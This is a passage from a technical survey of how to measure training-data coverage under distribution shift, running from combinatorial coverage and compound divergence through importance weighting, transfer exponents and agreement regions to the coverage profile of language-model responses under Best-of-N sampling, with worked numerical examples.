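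These figures probably overstate how well metric learning works. Choosing the best of three methods after seeing the results favours the learned features. The methods also used the class labels of all the data, including the test examples, so the learned features already reflected the correct answers.

Cody and Freeman calculated the share of training combinations absent from each part of the test data, because this had correlated more strongly with errors than the share of test combinations absent from training. This choice is less intuitive, since a combination that the test data lack cannot cause an error there. A further problem is that the result depends on the size of each part. A small part contains fewer combinations than a large one, so more of the training combinations will be absent from it.

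A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. If errors are random, a combination with frequency f is absent from a part with m examples with probability (1 − f)ᵐ. The decision tree got about 701 of the 762 examples in the Rice test sets right (92%) and 61 wrong. On the Yeast dataset, it got about 143 of 297 right and 154 wrong. The table assumes that features are independent and each feature's five bins are equally full, so a combination of t features has frequency f = 1/5ᵗ.

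| t | Rice, 701 right | Rice, 61 wrong | Yeast, 143 right | Yeast, 154 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Random errors would thus produce a large difference for Rice and almost none for Yeast. The published results follow the same pattern. Only the decision tree on Yeast had a difference near zero, and the difference tended to grow with accuracy, as one would expect if the shrinking number of wrong answers caused it.

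Real features are correlated and fill their bins unevenly, so the exact numbers would differ. But the size of the misclassified part alone could produce a difference, and the study does not separate this effect from a real link with errors. A fairer test would compare the misclassified examples with an equally large random sample of correctly classified ones.

Size has the opposite effect in the more intuitive direction. A larger part contains more rare combinations, which are the most likely to be missing from training, so the correctly classified part would tend to score worse. This might be why that direction correlated less with errors.

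### From presence to frequency

Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024), at Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), surveyed uses of combinatorial coverage throughout the development of machine-learning systems. Later work by the two institutions has focused on how often each combination occurs. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that one occurrence is often sufficient in software testing, because many software faults are deterministic and any test that contains the faulty combination will expose the fault. But a model learns from repeated examples, so one occurrence in its training data may have no effect on it.

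Their pilot study measured how unevenly combinations occurred in one dataset and how this affected several classical learning algorithms. The unevenness sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not necessarily remove it. Counting the examples of each combination is therefore more informative than recording only which combinations are present, but the counts don't predict accuracy directly.

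Engineers still check coverage by whether each category appears in the data. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) divides the conditions an aircraft may encounter into bins and requires at least one example in each. The paper acknowledges that one example per bin is too few to estimate the frequencies reliably, and recommends adding measures such as KL divergence. Those measures need a target distribution, however, and two flight parameters failed the check partly because the researchers had assumed a broad normal distribution, when real encounters cluster at small differences in altitude.

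### Compound divergence

Compound divergence depends mostly on whether a combination is present in the training data, and less on how often it appears. Keysers and colleagues devised it in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) to test whether language models can recombine familiar parts in new ways. They call the parts atoms and their combinations compounds. An ideal test has nearly the same atoms as the training data, in the same proportions, but very different compounds. If a model then does badly, unfamiliar atoms are unlikely to be the reason.

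The measure is one minus the Chernoff coefficient,

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α),

where pᵢ is a compound's share of the training data and qᵢ its share of the test data. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.1 for compounds. Raising a share to the power 0.1 brings even small shares fairly close to 1 (0.01 becomes 0.63), while a share of zero stays zero. Whether the training data contain a compound at all therefore matters more than how closely the frequencies match. For atoms they set α to 0.5, which makes the measure symmetric.

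The same formula works for any list of categories, including the earlier example of adults and children.

| Children's share, training → deployment | D with α = 0.1 | D with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% → 50% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 50% → 1% | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 0% → 50% | 0.46 | 0.29 |

For the first row, the sum is 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 + 0.99^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0.338 + 0.535 = 0.873, so D is 0.127. With α = 0.1, D is about twice as large for the dangerous shift as for the harmless one. D is much larger when a category has no training examples, but unlike KL(Q‖P), it is still finite.

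Small gaps can still go unnoticed. If a new category takes a share s of deployment and the others shrink in proportion, D is 1 − (1 − s)^0.9, or roughly 0.9s. If 5% of patients belong to a group with no training examples, D is 0.045, which is less than for the harmless shift in the second row.

Keysers and colleagues recommended testing models on splits with the highest possible compound divergence and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. On their dataset of questions and database queries, they found "a strong negative correlation between the compound divergence and the mean accuracy" of neural networks of the time.

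*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) applied the method to non-synthetic questions and found the resulting tests could be much harder than existing ones. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) used it to split a collection of videos labelled with 97 kinds of verb and 300 kinds of noun, keeping the atom divergence below 0.02 and the compound divergence above 0.6.

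Recent results indicate that compound divergence alone does not measure difficulty. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to translate simple instructions into commands. They made 120 training sets of roughly equal size, most with extra made-up verbs or phrase structures, and always used the same test set. One test required the model to translate long instructions containing "jump" after seeing the word only as a one-word instruction in training.

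Accuracy rose from 0–3% to 60–90% as the researchers added more words or structures of the type under test. Compound divergence also rose, and its correlation with accuracy was between 0.89 and 0.96 in the three kinds of test.

The formula explains part of this. If the training data match deployment perfectly, D is 0. If compounds that never occur in deployment are then added until they make up half the training data, the shares of all the others halve and D rises to 0.07. If they make up nine-tenths, D rises to 0.21. The added compounds raise D even when they help the model learn a general rule.

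In another experiment, Moisio and colleagues' models had to interpret sentences such as "The pizza in the oven burned". In the training sentences, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects, never as subjects. Accuracy was about 2% and did not improve when the researchers added 60% more sentences of the same kinds. It rose to 73% after they added noun phrases with adjectives, participles, relative clauses and plurals, and new verb tenses, and to 92% after they added two artificial constructions.

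The tested combination was absent from the training data throughout, so a count of missing combinations would have shown the same gap at 2% accuracy and at 92%. A model's ability to handle such a gap depends partly on the variety of related examples it was trained on. Moisio and colleagues note that pretrained language models have no trouble with this sentence structure. However, the models' pretraining data already contained it, so their success doesn't show that they can handle a structure absent from their training data.

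Variety can also reduce accuracy when the size of the training set is fixed, because each kind of example becomes rarer. In the experiment with instructions, models trained with 90 extra verbs handled "jump" correctly 93% of the time. Adding 90 new phrase structures without enlarging the training set lowered accuracy to 76%.

### Groups with too few examples

Database researchers have approached the problem by setting a minimum number of examples for each group. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) defines a pattern as a list of feature values, some fixed and others left open, such as "child, any sex, lying down". A pattern's coverage is the number of examples that match it, and the pattern is uncovered if this number is below a threshold τ.

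Any group within an uncovered group is also uncovered, so listing every uncovered group would be redundant. Asudeh and colleagues list only the maximal uncovered patterns, meaning those that would become covered if any one of their fixed values were left open. Suppose τ is 30 and a collection of X-rays includes 200 of children and 1,000 of patients lying down, but only 25 of children lying down. "Child, any sex, lying down" is then a maximal uncovered pattern. Girls lying down and boys lying down are also uncovered, but the list omits them.

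Even the list of maximal uncovered patterns can be very long. Asudeh and colleagues construct a dataset with n examples and n features that has n + C(n, n/2) of them. They incorrectly state that this is more than 2ⁿ (for n = 10 it is 262, against 1,024). But it does grow exponentially, so they are still right that no algorithm can always list the patterns in polynomial time. Their algorithms avoid checking every pattern where possible, and a domain expert removes unrealistic groups from the list, such as teenagers with graduate degrees.

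Another of their algorithms estimates the smallest set of new examples that would fill the remaining gaps. The exact problem is computationally hard because one new example can count towards several groups, so the algorithm finds an approximate answer. In a test on criminal records, a classifier with acceptable overall accuracy did badly on minority groups, and adding examples of those groups improved its performance on them. *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2021) extends the search for poorly covered regions to features that have no natural categories.

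The choice of τ is the weak point. Asudeh and colleagues suggest about 30, citing a rule from survey research that each minor subgroup needs 20 to 50 people, and say their experiments supported it. But estimating an average in a survey is much simpler than learning to recognise a disease in an image. The right threshold depends on the model and the task, and counting examples cannot determine it.

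### Weighting gaps by their frequency in deployment

A list of uncovered groups does not show how many of a model's inputs belong to them. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose adding up the probabilities of all the groups that have fewer than τ training examples. They assume that training and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. If the probabilities come from deployment data instead, the measure becomes

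B(τ) = Σ q(x), summed over the groups x with fewer than τ training examples.

Unlike the divergences, B depends on the number of training examples. Take τ = 30 and a training set of 1,000 X-rays. If children make up 1% of the training X-rays but 50% of the model's inputs after deployment, there are only 10 training X-rays of children, so B is 50%. If children instead fall from 50% to 1%, both groups have 500 training examples and B is 0. With a million training X-rays, B is 0 in both cases, because even 1% of them is 10,000 X-rays. The main drawback is the abrupt threshold. Adding a thirtieth X-ray of a child would lower B from 50% to 0, though the model would barely improve.

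Pal and colleagues propose using Good–Turing estimation, which estimates how much of a distribution a sample has missed, when there are no deployment data. The chance that the next input belongs to a group with no examples is approximately the number of groups with exactly one example, divided by the total number of examples. If 150 groups occur once each in 10,000 images, the chance is about 1.5%. This works only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, so it does not account for rare groups becoming common after deployment.

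Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of the probability lay in groups with fewer than five examples, both in movement data from wearable sensors and in hospital records. The hospital data covered only 275 admissions, which the researchers grouped by detailed diagnosis codes. They grouped the sensor data by finely divided measures of tilt and movement as well as by activity. Coarser groups would have given a lower figure. Their calculations also use each group's observed share as its probability, so groups with no examples contribute nothing, even though Good–Turing estimation is meant to account for them.

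### The number of combinations

The more features an analyst combines, the fewer examples there are of each combination. The table shows this for 10,000 examples with 20 features of five values each.

| t | Possible combinations | Average examples per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4,750 | 400 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 80 |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 16 |

At t = 4, the average combination has fewer than 30 examples even though the training set is fairly large. In practice, most combinations would have even fewer, because real data are concentrated in a few common ones. A small t keeps the counts manageable but misses gaps that only appear when more features are combined. Whether this matters depends on how many features a model's predictions combine. Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) investigated whether predictions often depend on interactions among only a few features, as software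 faults do.

Analysts can also leave out features that have no effect on the model. Lanus and Freeman describe a way to find them. For each combination, researchers remove it from the training data while keeping the training set the same size, train a new model, and compare its performance on test examples with and without that combination.

In a test on satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, natural environment and time of day affected both precision (the share of detections that were correct) and recall (the share of aircraft that the model found). The season affected only recall, and the maximum viewing angle affected neither, so an analyst could drop the viewing angle from the coverage calculation for that model. However, the method requires training a new model for every combination it tests. As the number of combinations grows, more models must be trained and the counts become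 smaller.

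## Measuring how much training data lies near deployment inputs

Counting examples per group requires a list of groups, but many inputs, such as images and continuous measurements, don't fall into natural groups. Another approach is to measure how much training data lies close to each deployment input. The theory behind it builds on importance weighting, a method of correcting for a known shift.

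### Importance weighting and effective sample size

Under covariate shift, labelled examples from the training distribution P are still valid evidence about deployment, but they occur in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each example's loss by the density ratio q(x)/p(x), where q is the deployment density and p is the training density. This works because the average of a quantity over deployment equals the training average of that quantity multiplied by the density ratio. *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer* (Viel, 2026) uses the same identity.

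In case 1 from the comparison of divergences, children make up 1% of chest X-rays in training and 50% in deployment. If a model errs on 5% of adults and 30% of children, its error rate on held-out images from the training distribution is 5.25%. Each group's weight is its deployment share divided by its training share, which gives 0.505 for adults and 50 for children. The weighted error rate is then 0.99 × 0.505 × 5% + 0.01 × 50 × 30% = 17.5%, the correct rate for deployment. Developers can use the same weights in the training loss, and weighted conformal prediction uses them to adjust prediction sets.

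The drawback is a loss of precision, because the estimate for half of the deployment population depends on very few images. With n examples in total, category i has about npᵢ of them. If losses have variance σ² within each category, the average loss in category i has variance σ²/(npᵢ). The overall estimate multiplies that average by qᵢ, so its variance is (σ²/n) × Σ qᵢ²/pᵢ. An average over N examples drawn from deployment in the right proportions would have variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

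N = n / Σ (qᵢ²/pᵢ)

In case 1, the sum is 0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01 = 25.25, so 1,000 training examples are equivalent to about 40 examples from deployment. In case 2, where children fall from 50% to 1%, the sum is 1.96, so 1,000 training examples are equivalent to about 510. The effective sample size is therefore almost 13 times larger for the harmless shift than for the dangerous one.

The sum Σ qᵢ²/pᵢ is the average density ratio over deployment inputs. It omits the logarithm used in KL(Q‖P), so small groups with large ratios count for much more. In the earlier example, a disease rising from 0.001% of images to 1% gave the same KL divergence as two common categories shifting from an even split to 67% and 33%. But the average density ratio is 11 for the disease and 1.12 for the common categories.

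Effective sample size still does not rank every pair of shifts correctly. If children rise from 1% to 10% of patients, 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of 550, slightly more than in the harmless case 2. This happens because effective sample size measures how precisely one can estimate a single overall average, and a group making up 10% of patients contributes little to that average. A model, however, has to learn the right answers for each kind of input.

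Weights also cannot account for kinds of input that are absent from training, so the weighted error rate leaves them out without any sign that they are missing.

### From density ratios to small balls

For continuous inputs, the density ratio at a point can be a poor guide to how much a model can learn there. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly over a unit square, while all deployment inputs lie on a line through its middle. The line has zero probability under P, so the density ratio does not exist and KL(Q‖P) is infinite. But a circle of radius 0.1 around a typical point on the line contains about 3.1% of the training distribution, so with 1,000 training examples the point has about 31 close neighbours.

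Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) argue in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* that such cases are common in practice, because high-dimensional data are often highly structured and developers often move from a general dataset to a more specialised one. They therefore compare the probabilities that P and Q assign to small balls. The ball B(x, r) contains every input within distance r of x, and P(B(x, r)) is the probability that a training example falls inside it.

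Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, show why this probability matters. They study a simple method that predicts the answer at x by averaging the answers of all training examples in B(x, r), or predicts 0 if there are none. Let f(x) be the true average answer at x. Its expected squared error has three sources:

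1. **Noise.** The ball contains about nP(B(x, r)) training examples. If each answer has noise with variance σ², their average has a variance of about σ²/(nP(B(x, r))).
2. **Empty balls.** The chance that no training example falls in the ball is (1 − P(B(x, r)))ⁿ, which is at most 1/(nP(B(x, r))). The squared error is then f(x)², which is at most F², where F is the largest absolute value of f.
3. **Distance.** Neighbours may have slightly different true answers. If answers at distance r differ by at most Lr^β, where L and β describe how smooth f is, this adds at most L²r^(2β).

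Both of the first two terms are proportional to 1/P(B(x, r)). Averaging over deployment inputs gives

error ≤ c × [L²r^(2β) + (σ² + F²)/n × ρ(r)], where ρ(r) is the average of 1/P(B(x, r)) over x drawn from Q

and c is a constant. The quantity ρ(r) is Pathak and colleagues' measure of shift. Although they call it a similarity measure, a higher value means a harder shift.

The same reasoning works for categories if we replace the ball with the category. The measure is then Σ qᵢ/pᵢ, which equals the number of categories when there is no shift.

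| Children's share, training → deployment | Effective sample size of 1,000 examples | Σ qᵢ/pᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% → 50% | 40 | 50.5 |
| 1% → 10% | 550 | 10.9 |
| 50% → 1% | 510 | 2 |
| No shift | 1,000 | 2 |

This measure ranks both rises in children above the harmless fall, which it scores the same as no shift. Dividing by n also makes it depend on the size of the training set, unlike the divergences. In case 1, the average variance is about 0.05σ² with 1,000 training examples and 0.00005σ² with a million.

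### A worked example

Let inputs be numbers between 0 and 1. The training density is p(x) = 2x, so values near 0 are rare in training, and deployment inputs are uniform. With r = 0.01, the calculation has three parts:

- **Between 0.01 and 0.99,** P(B(x, r)) is (x + r)² − (x − r)² = 4xr. Integrating 1/(4xr) gives 25 × ln 99 = 114.9.
- **Below 0.01,** the interval extends past 0, so its probability is (x + r)². The integral of 1/(x + r)² is 50.
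- **Above 0.99,** the integral is about 0.3.

The total is ρ(0.01) ≈ 165. The tenth of deployment inputs below 0.1 accounts for about 108 of it.

Swapping the distributions makes training inputs uniform and gives deployment inputs density 2x. Every interval away from the edges then contains 2% of the training distribution, and ρ(0.01) is about 50. This is exactly the value when training and deployment inputs are both uniform.

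| Measure | Training 2x, deployment uniform | Training uniform, deployment 2x | Both uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ(0.01) | 165 | 50 | 50 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31 | ln 2 − ½ ≈ 0.19 | 0 |
| Average density ratio | Infinite | 1.33 | 1 |

KL(Q‖P) ranks the two shifts correctly but makes the second well over half as large as the first, even though the second does not harm local averaging. The average density ratio is infinite for the first shift, so the effective sample size is zero, although local averaging still learns from such data.

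### Transfer exponents

As the training set grows, a local method can use smaller balls, which makes its neighbours more relevant. How fast its error falls depends on how quickly the balls run out of training data as they shrink. Kpotufe and Martinet summarise this in the transfer exponent γ, the smallest number for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

P(B(x, r)) ≥ C × r^γ × Q(B(x, r))

for essentially every deployment input x and every radius r up to the width of the input space, which is 1 here. An exponent of 0 means that balls never have much less probability in training than in deployment. With an exponent of 1, the ratio between the two probabilities can double each time the radius halves.

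| Training and deployment inputs | γ |
|---|---|
| The density ratio has an upper limit | 0 |
| Training density 2x, uniform deployment | 1 |
| Training on a square, deployment on a line through it | 1 |
| Training on a line, deployment on the square around it | Infinite |
| Some deployment inputs lie outside the training support | Infinite |

The exponent is therefore asymmetric. Kpotufe and Martinet contrast it with older distances in transfer theory, which are symmetric and can be large even when learning from the training data works well.

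However, the worst region sets the transfer exponent, no matter how few deployment inputs lie there. In the example with training density 2x, the exponent is 1 only because of the balls at 0. Pathak and colleagues instead use ρ(r), an average over deployment inputs, and measure how fast it grows as r shrinks. If ρ(r) is at most a constant times r^(−α), later work calls α an integrated transfer exponent. For inputs on an interval, α is at most γ + 1 and can be lower.

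In the worked example, γ = 1 only guarantees α = 2, which means that the squared error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2) for a function with β = 1. Pathak and colleagues give α = 1 and a rate of n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants, the first rate requires 10,000 examples for an error of 0.01 and the second requires 1,000. (The second rate is slightly too optimistic. The exact calculation gives ρ(r) ≈ [ln(1/r) + 2]/(4r), which grows a little faster than 1/r, so the true rate includes a logarithmic factor.)

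### What the rate theorems prove

The best radius balances the distance term, r^(2β), against the variance term, 1/(nr^α). This gives r = n^(−1/(2β+α)) and an error of order n^(−2β/(2β+α)). Without a shift, α equals d for inputs spread evenly in d dimensions, so a severe shift slows learning just as adding input dimensions would.

Pathak and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for inputs on an interval. For each α, there are distributions and smooth functions on which no method can achieve a faster rate. The best rate achievable in the worst case is called the minimax rate. The table gives these rates for β = 1, ignoring constants.

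| α | Squared error | Extra data needed to halve the error | Deployment examples worth 10,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as with no shift) | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as much | 10,000 |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much | 1,000 |
| 4 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much | 100 |

A few labelled deployment examples can therefore be more useful than a large training set. Kpotufe and Martinet prove similar rates for classification, and a standard nearest-neighbour classifier achieves them up to constants in nearly all cases. Their lower bound applies even to a learner that is given both input distributions exactly, so having the true density ratio would not improve the worst-case rate, although it might still help on a particular problem.

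Nobody knows γ in practice, so Kpotufe and Martinet adapt an earlier method for choosing which deployment inputs to label. The method pools the training and deployment inputs and finds the 2k nearest neighbours of each deployment input. An input needs no label if at least k of these neighbours already have labels or are due to receive them. The method applies this check for many values of k. It achieves nearly the optimal rate without an estimate of γ and is unlikely to select any inputs for labelling if the training set is large enough given the shift.

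All these results assume that the shift is covariate shift and that nearby inputs have similar answers. Pathak and colleagues also assume that the noise has limited variance. Under concept shift, a prediction can be precise but wrong even when the ball around the input contains many training examples.

### Inputs without an upper limit

When inputs such as incomes or waiting times have no fixed maximum, the average of 1/P(B(x, r)) can be infinite even without a shift, because inputs far out in the tail have almost no training data around them. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, instead averages p(x)^(−s) over deployment inputs, where p is the training density. The integrability index is the upper limit of the exponents s for which this average is finite. A high index means that few deployment inputs fall where the training density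 is low.

Suppose training inputs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and deployment inputs follow one with mean 2. The average is finite only for s below ½, so the index is ½. For a function of one variable with β = 1, the error then falls roughly as n^(−1/2). If the two distributions swap places, deployment shifts towards inputs that were common in training. The index is then 2 and the rate is n^(−2/3), the same as without a shift, up to logarithmic factors.

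Zamolodtchikov achieves these rates with a nearest-neighbour method that adapts the number of neighbours to each location. Combining training and deployment examples can give a faster rate than using either set alone. This can happen when the training data have the heavier tail, presumably because they cover extreme inputs while the deployment examples cover the centre.

The theory requires a ball's probability to be roughly proportional to the density at its centre. This condition excludes normal distributions, whose tails fall too quickly, and densities that drop to zero at a point as a power of the distance from it, such as 2x at x = 0.

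Viel studies the easier problem of estimating a deployment average, such as a model's error rate, from unlabelled deployment inputs. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each deployment input the loss of the closest labelled training example and averages the results, without estimating the density ratio. Viel's main conditions are that the average density ratio is finite, which the effective sample size also requires, and that the integral of q/√p is finite. If the training and deployment distributions are both exponential, both conditions hold when the deployment mean is less than twice the training mean.

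If the average loss varies smoothly with the input, the mean squared error with m deployment inputs and n training examples is at most of order 1/m + 1/n + n^(−2/d), where d is the data's intrinsic dimension and is at least 2. This dimension is lower than the number of features if the inputs lie near a lower-dimensional surface. When d = 10, halving the n^(−2/d) term takes 32 times as many training examples.

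Viel's method normally assigns a value of 0 to a deployment input with no neighbour within a set distance. Using that 0 in an estimate of a model's error rate would count the least covered inputs as correct, so one should report their share separately.

### Ensembles of random partitions

Random forests and similar methods average over the cells of a partition instead of over balls. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly (2026), in *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift*, adapt Pathak and colleagues' measure to such ensembles. Each member divides the input space at random, and the ensemble predicts at x by pooling the training examples from every cell that contains x. The measure becomes the average of 1/P(U), where U is the union of those cells. Adding members never shrinks U, so it never increases the measure.

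Suppose the cell around an input is equally likely to contain 0.01% or 1% of the training distribution, and the smaller cell always lies inside the larger one. P is the fraction of the training distribution inside the cell, or inside the union of the cells if there are several partitions. With one partition, the average of 1/P is (10,000 + 100)/2 = 5,050. With ten independent partitions, the chance that all ten cells are small is about 1 in 1,000, so the average falls to about 110. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly's error bound multiplies the noise variance by the number of partitions, but ten times 110 is still far below 5,050.

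An ensemble of Mondrian partitions, a common kind of random partition, can provably achieve the minimax rate under a class of severe shifts if the ensemble is large enough. A single partition can fail because some of its cells are too small. The results suggest that more severe shifts require larger ensembles. However, the proofs assume that the partitions are made without looking at the training data, whereas standard random forests choose their splits to fit the data.

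### Limits of ball-mass measures

The simplest estimate of ρ(r) counts the training examples within distance r of each deployment input and averages n divided by the count. This estimate is unreliable where coverage is poor. In the example with training density 2x, the ball of radius 0.01 around 0 contains 0.01% of the training distribution. With 1,000 training examples, the ball is empty about 90% of the time, which makes the estimate infinite. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly's bound avoids infinite terms by limiting each term to n.

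High dimensions make the problem much worse. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. In one dimension, a smaller cube with sides of 0.2 contains 20% of them, but in ten dimensions it contains only about one in ten million. With a million training examples, the smaller cube would usually be empty. To contain 1% of the data, it would need sides of 0.63, and examples that far apart may have little in common. Embeddings can reduce the number of dimensions, but the result then depends on which differences the network represents.

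The theory also does not directly describe models that extrapolate. If the true relation is a straight line, linear regression trained on inputs from 0 to 0.5 can predict well from 0.5 to 1, although γ is infinite. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which apply to the worst smooth function. Deep networks can also learn rules that hold far from any training example, as the small Transformers did when they interpreted sentence structures absent from their training data. For such models, a high ρ(r) shows that training data are scarce near deployment inputs but doesn't predict the size of the error.

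Columbia University's *Lecture 3* summarises two results on kernel ridge regression, which fits one smooth function to all the data. The first is that deployment error stays under control if the density ratio has an upper limit and the true function belongs to the family the method can represent. The second is a similar result for unbounded ratios using pseudo-labelling, where a model's predictions serve as substitute labels.

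### Guarantees without shared support

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, use a method that does not require training data near each deployment input. They start with a fixed set of classification rules and keep those that classify every training example correctly. The remaining rules form the version space. The agreement region is the set of inputs on which all of these rules give the same answer, and the disagreement region is the set of all other inputs. If the true rule is in the original set, it is also in the version space, so the shared answer is correct throughout the agreement region.

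Suppose each rule classifies a heart as enlarged if the ratio of heart width to chest width is above some threshold. In training, the highest normal ratio is 0.49 and the lowest enlarged one is 0.51. Every rule that fits the training data has its threshold between these two values, so all of them classify a heart with a ratio of 0.70 as enlarged. If the training data contain no ratio above 0.55 and all deployment inputs are above 0.60, every prediction still has a guarantee, even though the two supports do not overlap and the transfer exponent is infinite.

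The relevant measure is therefore the share of deployment inputs that fall in the disagreement region. Like coverage, this share depends on the direction of the shift, but in a different way. If deployment inputs concentrate between 0.49 and 0.51, no prediction is guaranteed to be correct, however close the nearest training examples are.

A learner that never offers a guarantee is trivially reliable, so Balcan and colleagues look for one that offers guarantees on as many inputs as possible. They refine an existing measure, the disagreement coefficient, to measure how well guarantees transfer from P to Q. The original coefficient measures how large the disagreement region still is when all the remaining rules are nearly correct. They use the refined version to bound the share of inputs that receive a guarantee, both for linear classifiers when P and Q belong to certain families of well-behaved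 distributions and for classifiers with smooth boundaries.

To check whether a new input is in the agreement region, one can add it to the training data with each label in turn and try to fit a rule. If only one label allows a perfect fit, the input is in the region. This is practical for simple sets of rules, but a large neural network can often fit either label. If the set contains every possible rule, the agreement region contains only the training inputs, so no new input has a guarantee.

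The guarantee also requires the true rule to be in the set. No single threshold on the heart-to-chest ratio is correct for both infants and adults. A model trained on adults would classify a healthy infant with a ratio of 0.55 as having an enlarged heart, and every remaining rule would agree. Balcan and colleagues extend their results to sets with no perfect rule by keeping every rule whose training error is below a chosen level. Raising that level keeps more rules, which can only shrink the agreement region.

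## Measuring coverage of a language model's responses

The measures so far compare a model's inputs with its training data. Language models also produce long outputs, and *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure, called the coverage profile, of how well a model covers the responses in its data. It measures whether the model gives enough probability to good responses. One can apply the same formula to inputs, but the coverage profile itself doesn't measure whether they resemble the training data.

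Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. In post-training, developers adapt the model to particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful responses. The usual measure of pre-training is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. It equals the KL divergence between the data and the model plus a constant, so lowering one lowers the other. But several studies have found that a model with lower cross-entropy can perform worse after post-training, and Chen and colleagues investigated why.

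### The coverage profile and KL divergence

Let x be a prompt and y a complete response. D(y|x) is the response's probability in the data, and π(y|x) is the probability the model gives it. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that D(y|x)/π(y|x) ≥ N,

where x is a random prompt and y is a response drawn from the data. If Cov₁₀₀ is 0.02, then 2% of the responses in the data are at least 100 times likelier under the data than under the model. Despite the name, a low value is good.

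Other researchers use "coverage" to mean a different measure. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), it means Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A higher Pass@k is better.

KL(D‖π) is the mean of the log ratio ln[D(y|x)/π(y|x)] over responses from the data. The coverage profile measures the upper tail of this log ratio, as the share of responses for which it is at least ln N. Two models can have the same KL divergence but very different coverage profiles.

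- Model A gives the unusual answers a thousandth of their probability in the data and divides the rest among the other answers. Its KL divergence is 0.05 × ln 1,000 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99995) = 0.297.
- Model B gives every answer in the data 74% of its proper probability and wastes the remaining 26% on nonsense. Its KL divergence is ln(1/0.743), which is also 0.297.

Cov₁₀ is 5% for model A, which will almost never produce an unusual answer, and 0 for model B, which produces every kind of answer nearly as often as it appears in the data.

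A low KL divergence does limit the tail. Chen and colleagues show that, for N greater than e (about 2.72),

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e).

| KL divergence | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.297 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | No limit | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

The limit falls slowly as N rises. A formula that uses only KL can't give a much lower limit, because some models come close to this one. Model A, for example, has a Cov₁₀₀₀ of 5%, and its limit is 5.02%. Model B has the same limit, but its Cov₁₀₀₀ is 0.

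### A case with infinite KL divergence

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible responses. Suppose the rarer one has a true frequency of 1%, and training sets each response's probability to its share of the training examples. With 100 examples, there is a 37% chance that the rare response never appears. The model then gives it a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. The expected KL divergence is infinite for a training set of any size, because there is always some chance that the rare response is missing.

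The coverage profile stays small and, unlike an infinite KL divergence, measures how much of the data the model fails to cover. If the rare response is missing, that share is 1%, so Cov_N is 1% for every N. With 10,000 examples, the chance that the model gives the rare response at most half its true probability is under one in a million, and otherwise Cov₂ is 0. In general, Cov_N is at most of order 1/n with high probability, where n is the number of examples.

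### Best-of-N sampling

In Best-of-N sampling, a model produces N responses to a prompt, a scoring program rates them, and the user receives the best one. If the score only records whether a response is correct, the success rate is Pass@N, the chance that at least one of the N responses is correct.

Suppose all the answers to a question in the data are correct, but the model answers correctly only 1% of the time. Then 100 attempts will include a correct answer 63% of the time, and 300 attempts will include one 95% of the time. In general, a model that underweights good responses by a factor of M needs a few times M attempts. More precisely, Chen and colleagues show that if Cov_M is at most ½ and N is at least 2M × ln(1/ε), the success rate of Best-of-N is lower than that of the reference distribution by at most Cov_M + ε. For M = 100 and ε = 1%, 922 attempts are enough.

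They also prove a converse, which is why they call good coverage necessary. For any model and any N, there is a task on which Best-of-N does worse than the reference by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof constructs a task that rewards only the responses that the model underweights by a factor of 2N or more, so N attempts find a rewarded response at most half as often as a single draw from the reference. This bound is for the worst task and need not hold for others. If the data contain two correct proofs of a theorem and the model only writes one of them, Cov_N is high, but Best-of-N still succeeds on a task that accepts either proof.

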